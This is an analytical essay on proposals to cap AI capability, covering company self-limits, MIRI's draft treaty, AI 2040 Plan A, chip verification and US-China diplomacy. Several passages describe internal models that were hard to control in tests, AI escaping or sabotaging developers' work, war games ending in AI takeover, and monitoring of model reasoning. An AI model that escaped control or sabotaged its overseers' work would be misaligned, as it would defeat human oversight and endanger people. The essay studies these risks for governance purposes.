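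Some evidence suggests that one company's limits can encourage others to adopt similar ones. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies built comparable filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU later began requiring companies to publish such frameworks. Imitation only partly explains the companies' policies, since the British government was urging developers to adopt them at the same time. But Anthropic's example probably made it easier for others to write their own.

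The practices that spread were ones a company can sustain whatever its rivals do. A filter costs about the same whether or not a competitor has one. Holding back on capability hurts a company more the faster its competitors move, and a company that falls behind becomes less attractive to researchers who want to work on the best models. The market pressure that spreads filters therefore works against a capability limit. This explanation fits the history of Anthropic's policy, since other companies adopted frameworks while Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise to pause.

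The events of autumn 2026 are better evidence for Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted real delays within a few months of each other, and both called for shared limits. However, OpenAI paused first, after its own accident, so Anthropic's example can't have been the main cause. They may have been reacting to the same frightening events. A clearer test would be whether a company that has had no serious incident and faces no legal requirement copies the six-week delay or the waiting period.

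Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. That may be true, but Fable 5.2 set a new record three weeks before he announced the delay. Whether the strategy has reduced total risk depends on how much slower the field would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

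### Holding a model back and not building it

Most of the limits companies have set for themselves apply to releasing models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

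A model that stays inside the company can't help a customer build a weapon, and rivals can't train on its answers. But thieves can still steal its weights, and the model can escape or sabotage the company's work. In 2023, Anthropic separated the risks of deploying a model from those of merely possessing one, and in 2026 it told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and release.

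An internal model can also speed up the development of the next one. A company that sells a weaker model and uses the stronger one for research may give up some revenue, but it keeps the research advantage and denies competitors a chance to copy the stronger model. Withholding a model is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a ceiling. It also makes a ceiling harder for outsiders to check, since tests of public models can't show how capable the internal ones are. The three-month lag that Raschka calculated also compares open models only with those the companies have released, so the companies' real lead is longer.

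OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's pretraining delay restrict what a company builds, while Anthropic's waiting period restricts how it uses a model it has already built. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra restricted only what customers could buy. An outsider can confirm that a model isn't on sale, but needs access to the company to know whether the model exists or what it is doing. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have that kind of access. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give evaluators such access, and to let the government block internal training and use as well as releases.

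## Proposals for a ceiling held by governments

A government can hold every company in its territory to the same limit, but not companies abroad. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

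Two detailed plans start with the United States and China and then bring in other countries. MIRI's draft, from November 2025, would stop AI near or below its present level. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, would let AI reach the level of the best human experts and hold it there for about five years in the late 2030s. It would then proceed to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task.

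### MIRI's draft agreement

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits on computation and research immediately, but a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This arrangement would let the limits keep up with better methods, but it would also let either government erode the ceiling by refusing to approve a reduction.

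The coalition would first find the world's existing AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption data, whistleblower tips and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Inspectors there would have continuous access to the chips and check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, which would be easier, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Old chips would therefore still matter even though new ones will soon far outnumber them.

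Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status would complicate any treaty that China signs. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Taiwan's arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, which lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft also prohibits research that would make general models more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for experts who disappear. An unfamiliar technique in a permitted training run would also suggest that someone had done prohibited research.

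Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and eventually whatever action was needed to disrupt the project. Other members wouldn't need to prove a violator's intent, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

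This requires stricter enforcement than nuclear treaties do, because the agreement would fail if even one superintelligence were built. People generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea built them after leaving.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story about what governments should do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explains the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026. In the story, two governments reach a deal in 2029 and halt new training for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. They then raise a shared capability ceiling until the mid-2030s, and stop when AIs match the best human experts but are cheaper and faster. Huge numbers of these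 AIs work on alignment and solve it by 2040. If they didn't, the governments would keep the ceiling fixed.

The plateau depends first on knowing where the chips are. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten) that the group expects governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to sites that both sides inspect.

The second support is what Kokotajlo calls total research transparency. Companies would publish what happens in their research data centres, including how they train their models, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, but people everywhere could see the research. Kokotajlo doesn't trust auditors who visit once a month, partly because a company could present dangerous work as harmless safety research. A rival company would have the expertise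 to recognise this and a motive to report it.

The weights would stay in guarded data centres, behind connections so slow that copying them out would take decades. Barnett puts the largest open models at about 1 terabyte. A connection that would take 20 years to transmit that much carries about 1,600 bytes, or some 400 tokens of text, per second. That might be enough for a research site, but a data centre with customers would need far more. The protection would therefore work much better if models were much larger by then.

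Finally, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since the deal began. In the story, new American data centres stand in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so each government can seize or destroy the other's without attacking its home territory. The chips would also stop working if the rival government stopped sending them a code. Kokotajlo's group calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

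The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, most likely because regulators approved a dangerous system believing it was safe. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

His group has also run about 100 war games. In some, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut AI down, but usually after an AI had already escaped. Around ten games began with both governments wanting something like Plan A, and these went better on average. In one or two of these, governments limited computation but didn't require transparency. The players learned little about alignment, a new American administration lifted the limits, and AI took over. Because the group designed the games, they are weak evidence about how real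 governments would behave, but they show how a limit can hold for years without anyone becoming better prepared for its end.

### Restricting methods or restricting chips

Plan A lets computing capacity grow and holds back algorithms. Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this creates an enormous overhang. In the plan, the world's stock of computation grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computation would make a runaway cycle of AI research about five times as fast. If computation has grown by a factor of *K* when the deal collapses, the cycle therefore runs faster by a factor of

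5^(log₁₀ *K*)

This gives 25 for 2033 and 625 for 2040. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Davidson adds that there would be an overhang of methods, because companies would publish even the algorithms that regulators forbade them to use.

The proposed answer is to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and act on it within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but here it would discourage a government from punishing a violator, since it would lose its own data centres in return.

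Suppose a government would destroy the data centres only if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the violation ends in catastrophe, *L* is what the country would lose in one, and *C* is the cost of losing the data centres and everything that depends on them. Set *L* at 1, meaning everything the country has. If *C* is 0.05, the government acts when it thinks the danger exceeds 5 per cent. If AI has spread through the economy and *C* is 0.6, it acts only above 60 per cent, and a rival can get away with any gamble that looks safer than that. So the threat weakens as the plan succeeds economically.

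China would have a further reason to hold back. Under the plan, China has 20 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent. Each country also keeps a reserve equal to the capacity it had before the deal. China holds 8 per cent of those reserves and the United States holds 80 per cent. If both countries lost their new data centres and had only their reserves left, China's capacity would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

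Kokotajlo accepts that a country might gamble and that others might not stop it. He wants destruction to require a serious sacrifice, because otherwise governments would threaten it over tariffs. He also argues that if other countries judge the danger too small to justify that sacrifice, based on years of slower, more public research, the world is still in a better position than it is now. This argument is fair when the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but less convincing when the alternative is a plan that never builds the extra computing capacity.

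Davidson leans towards such a plan, in which governments would stop the construction of data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build the computers. Governments could also switch from this plan to Plan A by allowing construction, whereas switching the other way would mean demolishing data centres that had become very valuable.

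Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but gives several arguments for his own version. He argues that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. He also argues that spare computation would let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. For example, models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language are easier to monitor than models that reason in unreadable numbers, but they may need ten times as much computation.

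The choice also affects what a secret project could achieve. If a government hides 1.5 per cent of the world's chips and the permitted stock then grows 100-fold, the hidden share falls to 0.015 per cent. Alexander reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a runaway cycle of AI research. If construction stops everywhere, the hidden share stays at 1.5 per cent, and the project benefits from any new algorithms that leak. Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale, because a small project that stole them could not use them. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that many of the most valuable algorithms work well only at large scale.

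Kokotajlo also argues that if a secret project with a hundredth of the world's chips could build superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could presumably do it in months. Anyone who considers hidden chips a fatal flaw in a deal should therefore worry even more about having no deal.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines those factories need. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the plan's authors replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more, because nobody else would be making progress. The commenter answered that chips probably wear out in about five years, and that a secret project would still have to build robots and factories where others could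 see them.

| Design | What keeps growing | If the deal collapses | A secret project's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips quickly, methods slowly | An extremely fast race, unless both sides destroy the new data centres | A tiny share of computation, but free access to published methods |
| Davidson's alternative | Methods | A race with better methods, but new data centres take time to build | Keeps its share of computation and gains from leaks |
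| MIRI's draft | Little, if the research limits hold | A race using chips that are already in monitored sites | Few methods to copy, but no permitted project moving ahead of it |
| Dismantled supply chain | Methods, unless governments restrict them too | A decade or more of rebuilding first | Chips that wear out, but no permitted rival |

MIRI's draft would restrict chips and methods but keep existing chips in use so that people can still use today's models. Scher and colleagues admit that this may leave too little time to stop a violator, and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules.

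The commenter's best argument is that regulators would act too slowly to stop new algorithms from spreading. The commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper on a minor improvement but leaves out important details. By the time an overworked American agency has noticed, asked questions and reached the president, competitors everywhere have copied the method. The commenter doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but trusts them to control factories. This view of governments seems right, and it is a reason to rely more on controlling chips than Plan A does.

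### Why the height of the ceiling matters

A ceiling on AI capability is much easier to police if it is set below the point at which AI can automate AI research. Below that point, inspectors need to watch only training, which takes large clusters, and people can run existing models freely. A model that can automate research could find better methods without a large training run, and it can run on a handful of chips. Inspectors would then have to watch small clusters too, and find out what the models on them were working on.

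Governments couldn't solve this by ordering the developer to delete the model. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and it is hardest when the developer is hiding a copy. A government can raise a ceiling that proves too low, but it can't reliably lower one below the capability of a model that already exists.

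Plan A's ceiling lies above this point. Kokotajlo imagines a billion expert-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people, which would do 100 billion years of research work each year. If one millionth of that went into forbidden research, those 100,000 years of work would be more than all the human researchers in MIRI's estimate could do in a year. Most of this research would need computation for experiments, which inspectors could see more easily. But the ceiling would hold only if monitoring caught nearly all of the forbidden research.

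A high ceiling also has advantages. People get more of what they want from AI, so they have less reason to break the limit, and the permitted projects stay ahead of any secret one. Whether these advantages outweigh the extra monitoring depends on how well the monitoring works, which governments would learn only after they had built the models.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how easily they could recover.

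| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Developers defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips | Algorithms keep improving |
| AI companies gain political influence | Chip production spreads to more places | A new kind of AI needs far less computation, or longer running makes existing models dangerous |
| States refuse international inspection | Training works well across many small sites | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model |
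| Nobody deters or punishes violations | Restrictions on research fail | Someone releases such a model |
| | Society comes to depend on AI | Someone releases an AI that can survive and spread by itself |
| | More countries become important in AI, or major powers go to war | |

The political failures are mostly reversible, while those in the last column all involve knowledge or software that people can copy. Political will can return after a frightening accident, as it sometimes did in the war games, but a published algorithm can't be withdrawn. This supports MIRI's preference for stopping early. However, Barnett also thinks nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are, so a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late, but can't show that it had to act if it moves early.

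### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres are used only as their owners say, and that there are no undeclared ones large enough to matter. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computation useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which makes checking for undeclared ones easier than it sounds. Confirming how declared centres are used is mostly an engineering problem, and much of the engineering is unfinished.

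| What inspectors would establish | Means | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Declarations, satellite images, sales and power records | Possible now |
| That chips are switched off | Inspectors beside the machines | Possible now, but nobody can use the chips |
| That chips run existing models and don't train new ones | Monitoring devices fitted to data centres | Prototypes; estimates run from six months to two years |
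| That a site obeys the rules, without learning its secrets | An AI auditor that reports only yes or no | Not yet built |
| That nobody is doing forbidden research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Possible now, but not conclusive |
| That a model no longer exists | None known | Unsolved |

Kokotajlo concludes that a deal could begin tomorrow if both countries were willing to switch their machines off at first. He estimates that the initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that later costs would be 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. The equipment is therefore cheap compared with the business a country would lose by signing before the equipment was ready. Barnett is more cautious and wants the devices to get past demonstrations and withstand attack by a government.

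Some limits will probably remain unachievable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. A ceiling on the largest models would avoid most of that problem, though inspectors would still need access to any military data centre big enough to train one.

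### Whether a ceiling has to be temporary

The case for a limited term begins with how long treaties last. Alexander notes that the START treaties survived for about three decades and the Iran deal for barely two years before the American withdrawal. If a deal has a chance *h* of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts *T* years is

(1 − *h*)ᵀ

If *h* is 5 per cent, a deal has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 10 years, 36 per cent of lasting 20 and 8 per cent of lasting 50. Meanwhile, a secret project gets closer to its goal, and chips and algorithms improve until a university laboratory could train a dangerous model. Alexander also argues that AI could help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so waiting does more harm the longer it lasts. He concludes that governments should plan to get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

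Scher and colleagues argue for an open-ended halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot and still be too short. If governments prepare for a halt lasting decades, they can end it early if alignment turns out to be easy. If they prepare for only five years and need longer, they have to improvise an extension while everyone is getting ready to race. A fixed end date also gives governments a reason to cheat before it arrives, as a known end does in any repeated game.

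MIRI would end the halt when certain conditions were met. Scher and colleagues suggest a record, several years long, of solving alignment problems, established expert agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These aims are sensible, but all are harder to check than a date. Because the Council decides by consensus, a government that benefited from the halt could prolong it by continuing to judge that the conditions weren't met.

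This dispute rests on a disagreement about whether researchers can solve alignment with weak models. Kokotajlo thinks humans alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs might do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first such AIs would be trustworthy, or that people could get reliable help from them if they weren't. If Kokotajlo is right, a low ceiling would make alignment harder to solve, because researchers couldn't build the AI assistants they need. If Scher and colleagues are right, letting AI reach expert level means taking much of the risk that the ceiling was meant to avoid.

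The two positions are fairly close. Plan A lets the pause continue if alignment remains unsolved, and MIRI expects its agreement may fail before the work is done. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a full shutdown if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades.

### Cost and power

Amodei wants slower progress but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The Institute for Progress also stresses the drawbacks and uncertainty of strict limits. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, or doubts that anyone can estimate it, has no reason to accept the same drawbacks.

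The AI Futures Project replies that its slowdown would hardly feel like one, since it expects the economy to roughly double every year even under the deal. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo as saying "We’re not exactly de-growthers". But few economists share this forecast. If AI matters much less than the forecast assumes, the deal's economic cost would be lower than critics fear, and the deal would also be less necessary.

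Other critics fear that enforcement would concentrate power. MIRI's draft would gather chips into supervised sites and keep track of researchers, under a council that starts with two governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Kokotajlo denies that Plan A creates a global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies. He also thinks public research would make it much harder for a president or a chief executive to give AIs secret loyalties. Both replies are strong if superintelligence is near, but if it's decades away, governments would acquire the new powers long before the danger that justifies them arises.

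Davidson fears that Plan A could end in a single dictator ruling the world. The plan would publish the leading algorithms and bring China closer to the United States in chips, so if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would have a better chance of winning the race than it has now. He still thinks the plan would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the danger of a dictatorship.

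Inspectors wouldn't need to monitor people's own computers, at least at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the share would fall to 0.02 to 0.04 per cent after five years. Scher and colleagues dislike their own limits on research but defend them with a similar argument. Without the limits, governments would eventually have to choose between monitoring everybody's computer and giving up the ceiling.

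### Whether the United States and China would agree

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step limited what AI systems anyone may build. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The Shenzhen statement of November 2026 gave no timetable even for talks on nuclear weapons.

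Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect their position to improve with time. They might want a deal if accidents persuaded them of the danger, or if they concluded that the American advantage in chips would last until superintelligence arrived. He suspects that the United States would be more reluctant, even though it is more likely to take the danger seriously, because the country in the lead can more easily convince itself that things are going well.

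American export controls may also have made a deal harder. Smugglers who bring chips into China don't report them to Beijing, so a Chinese government that wanted to prove its good faith might be unable to account for every chip in the country. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

MIRI proposes moving towards the full agreement in stages, starting with steps that build confidence and make AI development more transparent. Barnett suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. Both steps would be useful even if no treaty followed, and neither would require a company to stop anything.

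Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has come to wish that its story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. Richard Ngo, a critic of the plan, had argued that domestic politics might drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computation for customers, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China would gain only a little ground, because it learns so much from American models. The American government would also enter the talks having already accepted the limits it was asking China to adopt.
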